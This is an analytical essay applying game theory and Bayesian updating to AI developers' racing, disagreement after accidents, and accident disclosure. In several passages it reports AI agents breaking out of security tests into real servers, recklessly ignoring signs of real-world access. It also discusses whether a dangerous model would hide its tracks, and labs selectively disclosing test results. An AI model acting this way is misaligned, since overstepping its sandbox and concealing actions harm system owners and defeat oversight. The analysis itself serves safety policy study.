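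If the rival ignores an accident, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the rival is the responsive kind to 31%, and the developer's confidence that the rival will hold back falls to 22%. The developer then holds back only if it puts the danger above 42.4%, and a second ignored accident raises this threshold to 46.4%. Each accident may therefore make the developer more afraid but less willing to hold back. The rival may be drawing the same conclusion from the developer's failure to hold back, even if each would have done so had it expected the other to.

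Everyone can see when an accident brings no response, so this lesson is also public information. *Coordination and Social Learning* studies a similar game of repeated attempts and finds that players overreact to what they learn publicly from one another, for the same reason that they give extra weight to any public signal. One well-known accident that changed nothing could therefore discourage later restraint more than several that few people heard about.

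A failed attempt can also encourage people if many took part. In an extension of the 2007 model, players see rough signals of how many joined the previous attack. If turnout was large, they infer that the status quo is weaker than they had thought, which may offset the discouragement of failure and lead them to attack again immediately. Similarly, if four of five leading firms had agreed to slow down after an accident and the fifth refused, the four might reasonably try again after the next accident. They would lack this reason to try again if they knew only that the first attempt had failed, and not how many firms had been willing.

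### How well the theory fits AI developers

The small number of AI developers isn't a problem in itself, because van Damme and Carlsson's result is about exactly two players, although global games often describe crowds of speculators or depositors. Games with three or more unequal players are harder to analyze. Morris and Shin's survey describes a three-player game whose outcome depends on the precise form of the private errors, and a currency model whose outcome depends on whether one large trader knows more than the many small ones. With one dominant AI firm and several smaller ones, the theory might not predict an outcome without details that nobody could measure.

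A few firms can also talk to each other and act in turn, which a crowd of speculators can't easily do. Suppose both developers put the danger at 36%. If they choose at the same time, each needs to be 64% confident that the other will slow down before doing so itself. But if one can slow down first, openly and for good, the other earns 6 by following and 5.68 by racing, so it follows. If the other raced anyway, the first developer would be only 0.56 worse off than if both had raced, so moving first is worthwhile if it sees even a 7% chance that its rival will follow. Developers that can see what each other does have little need to guess, so the theory probably overstates how hard it is for two of them to coordinate.

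Competitors often can't see whether a rival has slowed down. A firm may announce that it has slowed down while training a stronger model internally, and a rival that suspects this has no reason to slow down too. Hidden actions also worsen the discouragement after an accident. If a developer holds back for six months without its rival noticing, the rival draws the same conclusion as if the developer had kept racing.

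When developers' positions are unequal, they must fear catastrophe more before joint restraint can hold. With unequal payoffs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from departing alone. If one developer earned 11 instead of 10 by racing alone, joint restraint would become possible only at 41.7%, and risk-dominant at 42.4%. This small advantage for one firm raises the threshold for both firms by almost five points.

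Faster safety research may not remove the need to guess what a rival will do. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the safety threshold, the racing equilibrium can survive even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

The theory's weakest assumption for AI may be that sufficiently frightened players hold back whatever the others do. Without that assumption, the chain of reasoning down from high estimates can't start. Suppose, as in the variation based on Tan's argument, that joining a rival's race adds no risk, so the chance of catastrophe in the dangerous state is 0.3 whether one developer races or both do. The chain of reasoning up from low estimates still rules out restraint at every estimate below 1/2. Above 1/2, racing and restraint are both equilibria. In this case, small private errors can make restraint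 harder to reach but can never guarantee it.

Common knowledge helps only players who would want to match each other's restraint. If an accident leaves both developers with beliefs below 1/3, each prefers to race even if it is sure the other will hold back. Making the accident common knowledge would then only assure each developer that the other will keep racing.

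## Why might competitors who saw the same accident go on disagreeing?

Competitors can all know about an accident, and know that the others know, yet disagree about what it means. Suppose two developers each think there is a 20% probability that the state is dangerous. An AI agent then breaks out of a security test and into another company's servers, leaving a full record of what it did. The first developer thinks such a breakout had a 60% chance of happening in the dangerous state and a 10% chance in the benign one. That is a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the developer's probability of the dangerous state from 20% to 60%.

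The second developer sees a correctable security lapse. It agrees that a dangerous system would be six times as likely to break out, but it thinks such a system would hide its tracks eleven times out of twelve. It therefore takes a break-in with a full record as evidence of a harmless system that was trying too hard. It puts the chance of such a break-in at 5% in the dangerous state and 10% in the benign one, a ratio of 1/2, and lowers its probability of the dangerous state to 11%.

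Both developers have applied Bayes' rule correctly. Their average belief has risen from 20% to about 36%, and if both held that belief, joint restraint would be an equilibrium in the earlier game. But their beliefs differ, so the first developer prefers to hold back whatever its rival does, while the second prefers to race.

### When disagreement should disappear

Two well-known theorems suggest that such disagreements should end. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

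To see why, suppose it were common knowledge that one developer puts the probability of danger at 60% and the other at 11%. The first may have private information, but whatever that information is, it must lead to 60%, or the figure would not be common knowledge. Averaging over everything the first developer might know therefore also gives 60%, so that is the probability of danger given only what is common knowledge. The same argument for the second developer gives 11%. But a shared prior can't give two different probabilities for the same event on the same information.

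The theorem is most useful when people disagree because they have seen different things. Suppose the developers had reached 60% and 11% by investigating separately and finding independent evidence, with likelihood ratios of 6 and 1/2. Each could work out the other's ratio from the belief the other announced. Both would then multiply the original odds by 6 × 1/2, or 3, and arrive at 43%.

Both developers in the example have read the same record, so neither has private evidence to share. They disagree about how a dangerous system would behave. A complete prior covers that question as well as whether AI is dangerous, so their priors differed from the start, even though both began with a 20% probability that AI is dangerous.

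David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 about people who start with different priors. As QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains, even two people who begin with very different probabilities will come to agree about the future if they watch the same endless stream of evidence and neither rules out anything the other considers possible.

The lecture simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At first, one gives heads a probability of 11% and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their probabilities of heads on the next toss are about 64% and 65%. (Strictly speaking, for a coin with a fixed bias, this convergence follows from a related theorem.) But they still assign probabilities that differ by 23 percentage points to some events defined over the whole future sequence of tosses.

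AI developers will not see 600 serious accidents with independent causes, and one of the first few might be a catastrophe. The theorem also concerns predictions of future evidence, so two developers could come to agree on how many agents will break out of tests next year and still disagree about whether those incidents are warning signs of a catastrophe.

### How the same evidence can push people apart

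In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart give the exact condition for this kind of split. Two people who update by Bayes' rule move further apart when the shared evidence has a likelihood ratio below 1 for the person who was less convinced at the start and above 1 for the other. If they started equally convinced, the ratio can be below 1 for either person, as long as it is above 1 for the other. In the example, the ratios are 1/2 and 6.

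In one of their examples, two polling experts learn which candidates have won their parties' primaries. The first expert thinks the winner in one party is the weakest candidate in the field, and the second thinks she is the strongest. The news lowers the first expert's probability that her party will win the general election from 42% to 33%, and raises the second's from 58% to 67%. Both responses are sensible, given what each expert already believed about the candidates.

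*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that people who are even slightly unsure how to interpret evidence can go on disagreeing after seeing an unlimited amount of it. The paper's example is an inspection for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but if inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would begin to suspect their instruments.

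Their main example can be adapted to AI. Suppose two developers follow a long series of incidents and record the share in which a model knowingly broke its instructions. The first developer starts with a probability of 2/3 that AI is dangerous. It expects the share to settle within half a percentage point of 70% if AI is dangerous and of 30% if AI is benign. The second starts with a probability of 1/3 and expects 72% if AI is dangerous and 28% if it is benign, with the same margin. Each allows a 1% chance that the incidents are uninformative, in which case any share is equally likely.

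If the share settles at 70%, the first developer becomes almost certain that AI is dangerous. The second had expected 72%, so it concludes that the incidents are uninformative and still puts the probability of danger at 1/3. If the share settles at 72%, the second becomes almost certain that AI is dangerous and the first stays at 2/3. Whatever the share, their beliefs end up at least about 33 percentage points apart. Each developer was nearly sure beforehand that it would learn the truth and that its rival would not.

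This outcome depends on what people believe about unlikely results. Acemoglu and colleagues find that agreement survives in their standard example if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off very fast, as in a normal distribution, but not if it falls off more slowly. They also find that when the doubt is small, beliefs can stay close for a long time before separating. Developers who agreed after the first several accidents might therefore disagree again later, once finer details of the evidence began to matter.

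### One accident, two questions

People can also diverge even when they agree about what a piece of evidence shows, if their conclusion also depends on a second question. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) describes a country deciding whether to help rebels overthrow a foreign dictator. Citizens may all learn the same things about the rebels, yet those who think the dictator is hostile become surer that the rebels would be an improvement, while those who think he is fairly friendly become surer that the rebels would be worse.

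For AI, the two questions might be how capable systems will soon be and whether training gives them the aims developers want. Suppose two developers agree that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if systems stay weak enough to blunder, 40% if they become highly capable with bad aims, and 5% if they become highly capable with good aims. The first thinks bad aims are 70% likely, and the second thinks 30%.

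An accident then reveals surprising skill, and both developers raise the probability of highly capable systems from 50% to 90%. The first developer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe rises from about 25% to 29%. The second developer's estimate falls from 18% to 16%, because it expects skilled systems with good aims to make fewer dangerous mistakes. More evidence about the systems' skill would widen the gap, so an investigation would have to produce evidence about their aims to bring the two estimates together.

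Andreoni and Mylovanov tested this idea in a laboratory experiment in which the answer depended on two facts. Each participant received a private clue about one fact, and then everyone saw a series of public clues. In one group, all the public clues concerned the other fact, and opinions diverged. In the comparison group, the public clues covered both facts, so in theory they should eventually outweigh differences in the private clues.

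In the last round, participants saw what the others in their group had chosen in every earlier round. They could have used these choices to work out one another's private clues and reach agreement, but a sizeable minority still disagreed. On average, participants gave their own information more than twice the weight of the information they could infer from the other five. About a fifth had taken sides in the first round, before they had any reason to, and they gave their own information more than ten times the weight of what they could infer from the others. The rest gave their own information about 50% more weight, a difference that was not statistically significant.

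Study participants discounted information when they had to infer it from other people's choices, but not when they saw it directly. A rival might likewise learn more from the records of an accident than from seeing the firm involved slow down, because the rival could attribute the slowdown to poor judgement or excessive caution.

### Murky accidents

Beliefs diverge in the opening example because people disagree about how likely each kind of accident is in each state. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2013) proved in *Polarization and Ambiguity* that two people who use Bayes' rule can't move their beliefs in opposite directions if they agree on these probabilities. But they also found that people who agree may still diverge if they dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are right.

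In their model, a person predicts whether something is true by choosing a number between 0 and 1, and loses more the further the number is from the truth. Predicting 1/2 is a perfect hedge because the loss is the same either way. A person who dislikes ambiguity plans in advance how to respond to each possible signal, and makes the plan less extreme to avoid doing too badly in either case. The reason for hedging changes once a signal arrives, so to stick to the plan, the person has to update differently from Bayes' rule. The size and direction of the difference depend on the initial belief.

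Two people with sufficiently extreme and opposite beliefs then move further apart after a signal that is equally likely in both states. The strongest signal in either direction, however, moves everyone the same way. If developers behave like this, an unmistakably alarming accident would worry all of them, while an ambiguous one could reinforce whatever worry or confidence each already had.

### Honest disagreement or motivated reasoning?

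A developer that profits from racing has a reason to find accidents reassuring. It may treat every failure as a lapse it can correct, or take a rival's accident as proof that it is safer than the rival. Outsiders might therefore dismiss its claim to be safer as an excuse.

Divergence alone can't show whether they would be right. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave people with opposing views on the death penalty the same evidence about it. The two sides moved further apart, and many psychologists concluded that the participants had reasoned badly. But Nielsen and Stewart's condition shows that good reasoners can diverge too. Bullock, who compares citizens' reactions to news with Bayesian learning, argues that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias.

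Asking a developer in advance how it would respond to each possible outcome would reveal more. Under Bayes' rule, the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is, must equal its prior. The second developer in the example would move from 20% to 11% after an open break-in, so it should move up to about 21% if no such break-in happens. If it says that a quiet year would also make danger seem less likely, its beliefs are inconsistent. (It could consistently expect both outcomes to lower the future risk, if an accident would lead to a repair, but not to lower the probability that its present systems are dangerous.)

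Another test is to remove the names from accident records and ask each firm's staff to assess them. Honest reviewers who think open break-ins are harmless should think so whichever firm's model was responsible. If they excused their own firm's accidents but condemned identical ones elsewhere, self-interest would be a better explanation. The firm could also state when its repair should stop the behaviour and what it would conclude if the behaviour returned. If it refused to name any result that would change its mind, that would count against it.

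Comparing the views of people who profit from racing with those of people who don't is less conclusive. *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety concerns. People who think the danger is small are more likely to join such a firm and stay, so opinions inside and outside it would differ even if money influenced nobody's reasoning. Following the same people as their financial stakes changed would be more informative.

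The two kinds of disagreement call for different remedies. Evidence about the behaviour of dangerous systems could persuade an honest sceptic, but a developer protecting its profits would probably find a reason to reject that evidence too, until racing became less profitable.

### How forecasters disagree about AI

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI worked together to find out why. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median probability of 20% to AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent records, gave a median of 0.12%.

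After weeks of discussion, neither side had moved much closer to the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The two sides were much closer on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including lasting misery and large falls in population. The worried group gave these harms a 40% probability and the sceptics gave them 30%. This means much of the dispute was about when the harm would come and what form it would take.

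These forecasts are older than today's systems, but they show how far apart two informed groups can be before an accident. If we treat 20% and 0.12% as priors on the dangerous state, an accident that both groups assigned a likelihood ratio of 20 would move the worried group to 83% and the sceptics to 2.3%. The gap in percentage points would grow fourfold even though both groups agreed about the evidence. The sceptics would need a ratio of more than 400 to reach 1/3.

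Nordqvist reports that the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, described experts as still widely divided over how likely people are to lose control of advanced systems. The report found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not the combination that a loss of control would require.

### Misaligned models or poor containment?

Both sides could cite the accidents of 2026. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had acted against real systems during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. According to Nordqvist, the company found that a testing partner had mistakenly connected the test environments to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation and ran without the security safeguards included in Anthropic's released versions. These findings support the view that containment failed and better engineering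 could fix it.

But Anthropic also found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that they had access to the real world. This supports the view that they were misaligned, since a careful person who noticed such evidence would have stopped. The company added that the models had stuck to their assigned exercises and not concealed what they did.

Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations. If containment was the main problem, incidents should become rare once firms configure their tests correctly. If the models' behaviour was the main problem, similar models should also cause trouble through other gaps, including in ordinary use.

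Researchers could test the two explanations by rerunning the exercises in a securely isolated environment and adding increasingly strong signs that the targets were real. If the models stopped as the signs grew stronger, the original incidents would look more like a misunderstanding. If they carried on, better barriers would only hide the problem. Independent researchers should run these tests, because the published findings are the developer's own. Nordqvist reports that Anthropic has engaged METR, a research organisation, to investigate.

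The lack of concealment is harder to interpret. In the opening example, the second developer's reassurance depends entirely on its belief that a dangerous system would leave a full record only one time in twelve. A system that thinks it is in a simulation has less reason to hide its actions, so an open record from such a test is weaker evidence of harmless aims. Researchers could study this by training models to have harmful aims and measuring how often they leave a full record. If those models did so half the time, and the second developer accepted them as a fair guide, its ratio would rise from 1/2 to 3. Its belief in danger would then rise from 11% to 43%, which is high enough for joint restraint.

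### When the least worried competitor decides

How much this disagreement matters depends on whether one competitor can set the risk for everyone. One can in the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), where several players each choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions strengthen a player's technology and raise its chance of winning a prize, but if any player's restrictions are looser than some unknown critical level, a catastrophe destroys them all.

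Only the loosest restrictions affect the danger, so a player that is stricter than its rivals lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Players therefore all choose the same restrictions in any equilibrium where they don't choose at random. Those restrictions last only if no player would gain by loosening them. The player with the most to gain from loosening them is the one that values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe. Polborn calls it the most reckless player, and its preferences alone determine how much restraint the group can sustain.

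Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk destroying humanity by setting off a chain reaction in the atmosphere or the ocean. In Polborn's model, even a player who thought this way, and so gave winning no weight against catastrophe, would copy the restrictions of its most reckless rival.

Suppose there are two players, the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are, and a player with twice its rival's strength is eight times as likely to win. Suppose also that the more reckless player would accept a chance of catastrophe up to a tenth as large as its chance of winning. Polborn's formula then gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, and making the other player more cautious doesn't change that figure. If the reckless player valued winning only a tenth as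 much, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.7%.

Adding competitors makes the race somewhat safer in this model, as long as no one values the prize more than avoiding a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe falls from 6.7% with two competitors to 4.5% with five, because a small gain in strength is less likely to decide who wins. But if being slightly stronger is decisive enough, then in the only equilibrium no competitor adopts restrictions beyond the minimum, even if everyone fears a catastrophe far more than they want the prize.

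Polborn's players agree about the risk but differ in how much they want to win. The same reasoning applies to players who value winning equally but disagree about the risk, because a player that thinks catastrophe is less likely has more to gain by loosening its restrictions. If both players value winning as much as Polborn's reckless player does, and catastrophe is possible only in the dangerous state, the safest equilibrium depends on their beliefs as follows.

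| Beliefs in the dangerous state | Average belief | Chance of catastrophe if the state is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 20% | 33% |
| 60% and 60% | 60% | 11% |
| 60% and 20% | 40% | 33% |
| 60% and 11% | 36% | 60% |

An accident that raised both players' beliefs from 20% to 60% would cut the chance of catastrophe in the dangerous state by two-thirds. If it moved only one of them, the danger would stay the same even though the average belief would double. If the players responded as the two developers did in the opening example, the danger would nearly double even though the average belief would rise. The sceptic would accept the looser restrictions because it would estimate the overall chance of catastrophe at only 6.7%. The worried player would estimate it at 36% but still match the sceptic, because tightening its own restrictions would not reduce the risk.

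The result is this stark only because the stricter player's choice has no effect on the danger. In the earlier two-developer game, one racer creates less risk than two, so the worried developer slows down at a belief of 60% even though its rival races, and the chance of catastrophe in the dangerous state falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Where the loosest choice sets the risk, an investigation that brought the sceptic's belief back from 11% to 20% would nearly halve the danger, while one that moved the worried player from 60% to certainty would not reduce it at all.

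## Will a developer reveal its own accident, and will rivals believe it?

The two developers who disagreed about the breakout had both read the record of it. In practice, the firm whose model caused an accident is often the only one with the logs, and it decides whether to share them. Economists study such choices as disclosure games, in which an informed party decides whether to reveal verifiable evidence, and others draw conclusions if it stays silent.

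Suppose a fault in a developer's system is equally likely to have any severity from 0 (harmless) to 1 (nearly catastrophic). The developer has a record that proves the severity, and everyone knows the record exists. If the developer stays silent, observers judge it by the severity they expect. The developer wants them to think the fault is as mild as possible.

If developers never published their records, observers would expect a severity of 0.5, so any developer below 0.5 would do better by publishing. The developers still silent would then average 0.75, so those below 0.75 would publish too. The same reasoning raises the limit to 0.875, and so on, until only a developer with the worst possible fault has no reason to publish. Observers therefore assume that a silent developer has the worst possible fault, and they learn the severity of every other developer's fault from its published record.

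Economists call this unravelling and trace it to *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981). In Milgrom's paper, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* (Smith) gives a short proof. Applied to accident severity, a developer stays silent only if its fault is worse than the average fault observers assume among silent developers. But then the actual average among silent developers is also worse than observers assume, so their assumption was wrong.

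If unravelling worked for AI accidents, developers would disclose them without a law requiring it. Unravelling requires that the developer can prove what happened, that publishing has no downside, and that everyone knows the developer has the evidence.

### When nobody knows whether there is anything to reveal

Outsiders often don't know whether a developer has had an accident. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. As Smith explains, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* applies the idea to witnesses, where listeners may be unsure what the witness knows.

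Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed Dye's model. To apply it here, let *q* be the probability that the developer has a record, and let *T* be the severity above which it hides the record. A silent developer either has no record, with an average severity of 1/2, or is hiding one, with an average severity of (1 + *T*)/2. A developer with a severity of exactly *T* must be indifferent between publishing and hiding, so *T* equals the average severity of all silent developers:

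*T* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *q*(1 − *T*) × (1 + *T*)/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *T*)]

This simplifies to *qT*² − 2*T* + 1 = 0, which gives *T* = 1 / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

| Chance that the developer has a record | It hides severities above | Share of records it hides | Chance that a silent developer is hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 24% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

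Even if observers are 99% sure that the developer has a record, the developer hides the worst 9% of accidents. If the most severe accidents are also the most informative, rivals miss the warnings that would have changed their beliefs most.

In this model, as AI became more dangerous, developers would hide the same share of accidents, but the hidden ones would be worse. If severities ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the threshold at *q* = 50% would double to 1.17, and the developer would still hide 41% of its records. Smith shows that when news is normally distributed, the chance of disclosure also does not depend on the average or the spread.

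Observers who allow for concealment should find years without a reported accident less reassuring. In the earlier example with constant accident rates, two years without an accident lowered the probability of danger from 10% to 3.9%. If developers hid four-fifths of small accidents, whether or not the danger was real, two years without a reported accident would lower it only to 7.2%.

### Leaks, costs and candour

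A developer may disclose more when outsiders can learn that a record exists. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds that managers withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. In the severity example, suppose *q* is 50% and outsiders have an even chance of finding out whether the developer has a record, but not what it contains. The developer then hides only severities above 0.70, instead of 0.59. An employee who told a journalist that an internal report existed would therefore make publication more likely, even without leaking the report.

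A leak about the accident itself can expose earlier concealment. Suppose a developer has kept quiet about a fault with a severity of 0.75, and outsiders then learn that the severity is at least 0.7. If the developer stays silent, they will now estimate the severity at about 0.88, so it does better by publishing the record. But publishing also reveals that it had been withholding the record, as Jung and Kwon point out. A developer that fears for its reputation might still stay silent.

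Rumours are harder to predict because they may be false. In a model by Guttman and Kremer (2024), outside news may be real or fake, and a manager decides what to reveal before knowing what the news will be. Managers always reveal good enough results and never reveal bad enough ones. They reveal middling results only some of the time, so observers cannot infer much from one firm's silence about a middling accident. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, find that more public information can lead managers to reveal more rather than less.

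Publishing may also harm the developer, because an accident report can expose a security weakness or show rivals how a system works. Smith describes models by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in which disclosure has a fixed cost. If that cost is 0.1 on the severity scale, the developer hides every accident above 0.8, even when everyone knows it has a record. If the cost is 0.2, it hides every accident above 0.6.

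Firms forecast bad news more often than these models can explain, according to work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) that Smith cites. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear that investors will sue them for disclosing too late. An AI developer that expects to need the trust of governments and customers for years has similar reasons to report accidents. Those reasons are weaker for a developer that expects the race to end soon.

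### Who gains from the news

In a race, the effect of an accident report also depends on how rivals respond to it. Smith distinguishes news about one firm from news about the whole market. A firm that has cut its own costs gains by saying so, because its rivals then produce less, but a firm that discovers strong demand for a product they all sell would rather keep quiet, because its rivals would produce more.

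The incentives are reversed for bad news. A developer that reveals a fault found only in its own system loses customers, and rivals who think their own systems are safer may respond by racing faster, as in Tan's model. But if a developer reveals a danger common to all systems, its rivals may slow down, which helps the developer whether or not it slows down too.

The two-developer game shows how large this benefit can be. A developer that puts the probability of danger at 10% and races earns 2.4 if its rival races and 8.8 if its rival holds back, so it would gain 6.4 by frightening its rival into holding back. A developer that puts the probability at 60% holds back, and it earns −5.2 if its rival races and 6 if its rival also holds back, so it would gain 11.2 by frightening its rival. Because both developers would gain, the rival cannot tell from a warning alone whether the sender is sincere.

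| What the accident shows | The developer that had it wants to | Its rivals want to |
|---|---|---|
| A fault peculiar to that developer | Hide it or play it down | Publicise it and exaggerate it |
| A danger common to all, if the developer expects only its rivals to slow down | Publicise it and exaggerate it | Dismiss it in public |
| A danger common to all, if the developer expects customers or governments to turn against all AI | Hide it or play it down | Hide similar accidents of their own |

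A visible pause would make a warning more convincing, but it would not prove the sender sincere. The developer that puts the danger at only 10% would still earn more if both held back (6) than if both raced (2.4). It might therefore pause and exaggerate the danger to persuade its rival to join. The rival would also benefit if both really stopped, earning 6 instead of 2.4. But the rival would be worse off if the developer only pretended to stop and raced in secret, which the lag between internal and released systems in Fudenberg and Koh's model would allow.

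These incentives may depend on how firms compete. Smith describes a 1993 analysis by Darrough of firms that decide in advance whether to share what they learn. Firms that choose how much to produce share information about their own costs but not about demand, while firms that set prices do the opposite. Economists have not settled which kind of market AI development resembles, so the table is a guide to developers' motives rather than a reliable prediction of what they will do.

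### Choosing a cause

A developer can downplay an accident without saying anything false. Most accidents have several causes, and the developer can emphasise the one with the least worrying implications.

In the earlier example, either careless engineers or the system itself caused the monitoring failure. Observers who began at 10% stay there if they accept that the engineers were to blame, but rise to 24% if they cannot tell and to 69% if they accept that the system was to blame.

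A developer that wants to keep racing without interference would therefore prefer to blame its engineers. This makes it look careless, but it can promise to correct a small fault and avoid the suspicion that its training method produces systems that evade oversight. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down would prefer to blame the training method, especially if they use the same one. Either developer might also blame a contractor or a user.

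Observers can learn from a developer that blames its engineers but publishes no logs. If logs would show the cause of the accident, and developers have usable logs 90% of the time, observers should expect a developer whose logs support its account to publish them. Withheld logs are then about 11 times as likely in the dangerous state as in the benign one, and observers should raise their probability of the dangerous state to 55%. If developers had usable logs only half the time, the ratio would be about 4.5 and the probability would be 33%. A developer can therefore blame its engineers more safely if it keeps poor records.

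Developers sometimes report causes that reflect badly on them. In its assessment of its four incidents, Anthropic blamed its models' recklessness as well as its partner's mistake. The admission about the models is more credible because the company had less to gain by making it.

### Warnings that look like manoeuvres

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) argues that even evidence of an imminent danger will not bring collective action if rivals suspect that the sender has inflated it to slow them down. In the model, two competing AI labs each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

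The model's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay in an old state after conditions have changed. Labs fear losing their position in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they act, and even compelling warnings don't lead them to coordinate on safety.

The two-developer game shows why a lab might do this. Suppose both labs' private systems estimate the danger at 40%. A lab that held back alone would earn −2.8, compared with −2.4 if neither held back. Each lab therefore has a reason to set its threshold for holding back at 50%, where doing so alone becomes worthwhile. If both set that threshold, neither holds back at 40%. Each avoids a loss of 0.4 but gives up 8.4, since each would earn 6 if both held back.

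The labs might escape the trap by showing each other their evidence, but the model's second result is that selective disclosure can prevent this. A lab that chooses which evidence to reveal so that a warning looks more severe can undermine trust in any evidence the labs share.

Suppose a lab runs ten tests of whether its model deceives people. A dangerous model independently fails each test 40% of the time, and a benign one 10% of the time. If the lab publishes the result of one test chosen at random and it is a failure, the likelihood ratio is 4, which raises a rival's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 31%. But suppose the rival believes that the lab would publish one failure whenever it had at least one. The lab would have a failure to publish 99% of the time with a dangerous model and 65% of the time with a benign one, so the ratio is only 1.5 and the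 rival's estimate rises to 14.5%.

The warning could even backfire if the rival knows that there were ten tests and thinks an alarmist lab would publish every failure it had. The rival will then conclude that the model passed the other nine, which makes the ratio about 0.1 and lowers the rival's estimate to about 1%. If the lab instead published all ten results, four failures and six passes, the ratio would be about 22 and the rival's estimate would rise to 71%. The six passes are evidence of safety, but publishing them shows that the lab has not chosen only the alarming results.

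The paper also assesses whether current early warning systems are "strategy-proof", meaning that no lab could gain by misreporting. It offers a simple way to score warnings, based on a published safety case for AI scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and scheming is when an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

All this is about how labs would behave if they reasoned strategically. It does not show that any real lab has set its threshold too high, and a lab could also set a high threshold because it sincerely believes the danger is small.

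### Close enough to check

According to the early-warning model, rivals find a warning most credible when they are close to verifying the evidence themselves. A lab has less reason to exaggerate if it expects that a rival can soon run the same test and catch it.

In the two-developer game at 10%, a developer gains 6.4 if its rival believes an exaggerated warning. Suppose it loses 10 if the rival checks the claim and stops trusting the developer. Exaggerating then benefits the developer on average only if the chance of a check is below 39%. If both developers know the chance is higher, the rival can believe the warning before running any test.

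A rival that is close to being able to verify the danger can also better judge whether it applies to its own system. If the two firms train similar models in similar ways, the rival may be able to reproduce the behaviour within days. If the rival is two years behind, it has to take the leader's word that the behaviour is real and that its own models will develop it. A leader far ahead of everyone may therefore find it hardest to convince others of a danger it is the first to discover.

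Outside researchers could do the checking instead. But *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a lab falls behind its competitors if it is the only one to accept "hostile replication", in which outsiders try to refute its safety claims. Speed brings funding, staff and market position, and answering sceptics takes time. Even an honest lab could therefore avoid the scrutiny that would make rivals believe it.

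### What rivals should know about each other

An accident report may reveal how capable a system is as well as how dangerous it is. Rivals who read a detailed account of an AI agent breaking into a well-defended server learn what the developer's agents can do. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut back on safety to win when they learn they are close.

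In their model, each of two states starts with a level of research capability and chooses how much to invest in safety, from 0 to 1. Investing in safety reduces a state's performance in the race. The winner then uses the technology. It works with a probability equal to the winner's safety investment, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. The loser still gets some benefit if the technology works, but less when the two states are bitter enemies.

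Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race in which neither state knows even its own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own. Whether it is safer for both states to know both capabilities depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Public knowledge is safer when luck matters a lot, and more dangerous when the better performer almost always wins. In one of their numerical examples, it switches from safer to more dangerous at the point where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

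The danger of a close race is clearest when the better performer is certain to win. If losing to a successful rival is worth a tenth as much as winning, the leader's safety investment equals its lead in capability divided by 0.9. With a lead of 0.9, the leader can be perfectly safe. The chance of disaster rises to 50% with a lead of 0.45 and to 90% with a lead of 0.09.

A rival can best check a warning when its technology is similar to the developer's, but that is also when public knowledge of capabilities most encourages cutting corners on safety. A report would help most if it let rivals confirm the danger without showing them how close their capabilities were to the developer's. That might be possible if the accident came from a flaw in a common training method, but it is much harder if the alarm is about what the system was able to do.

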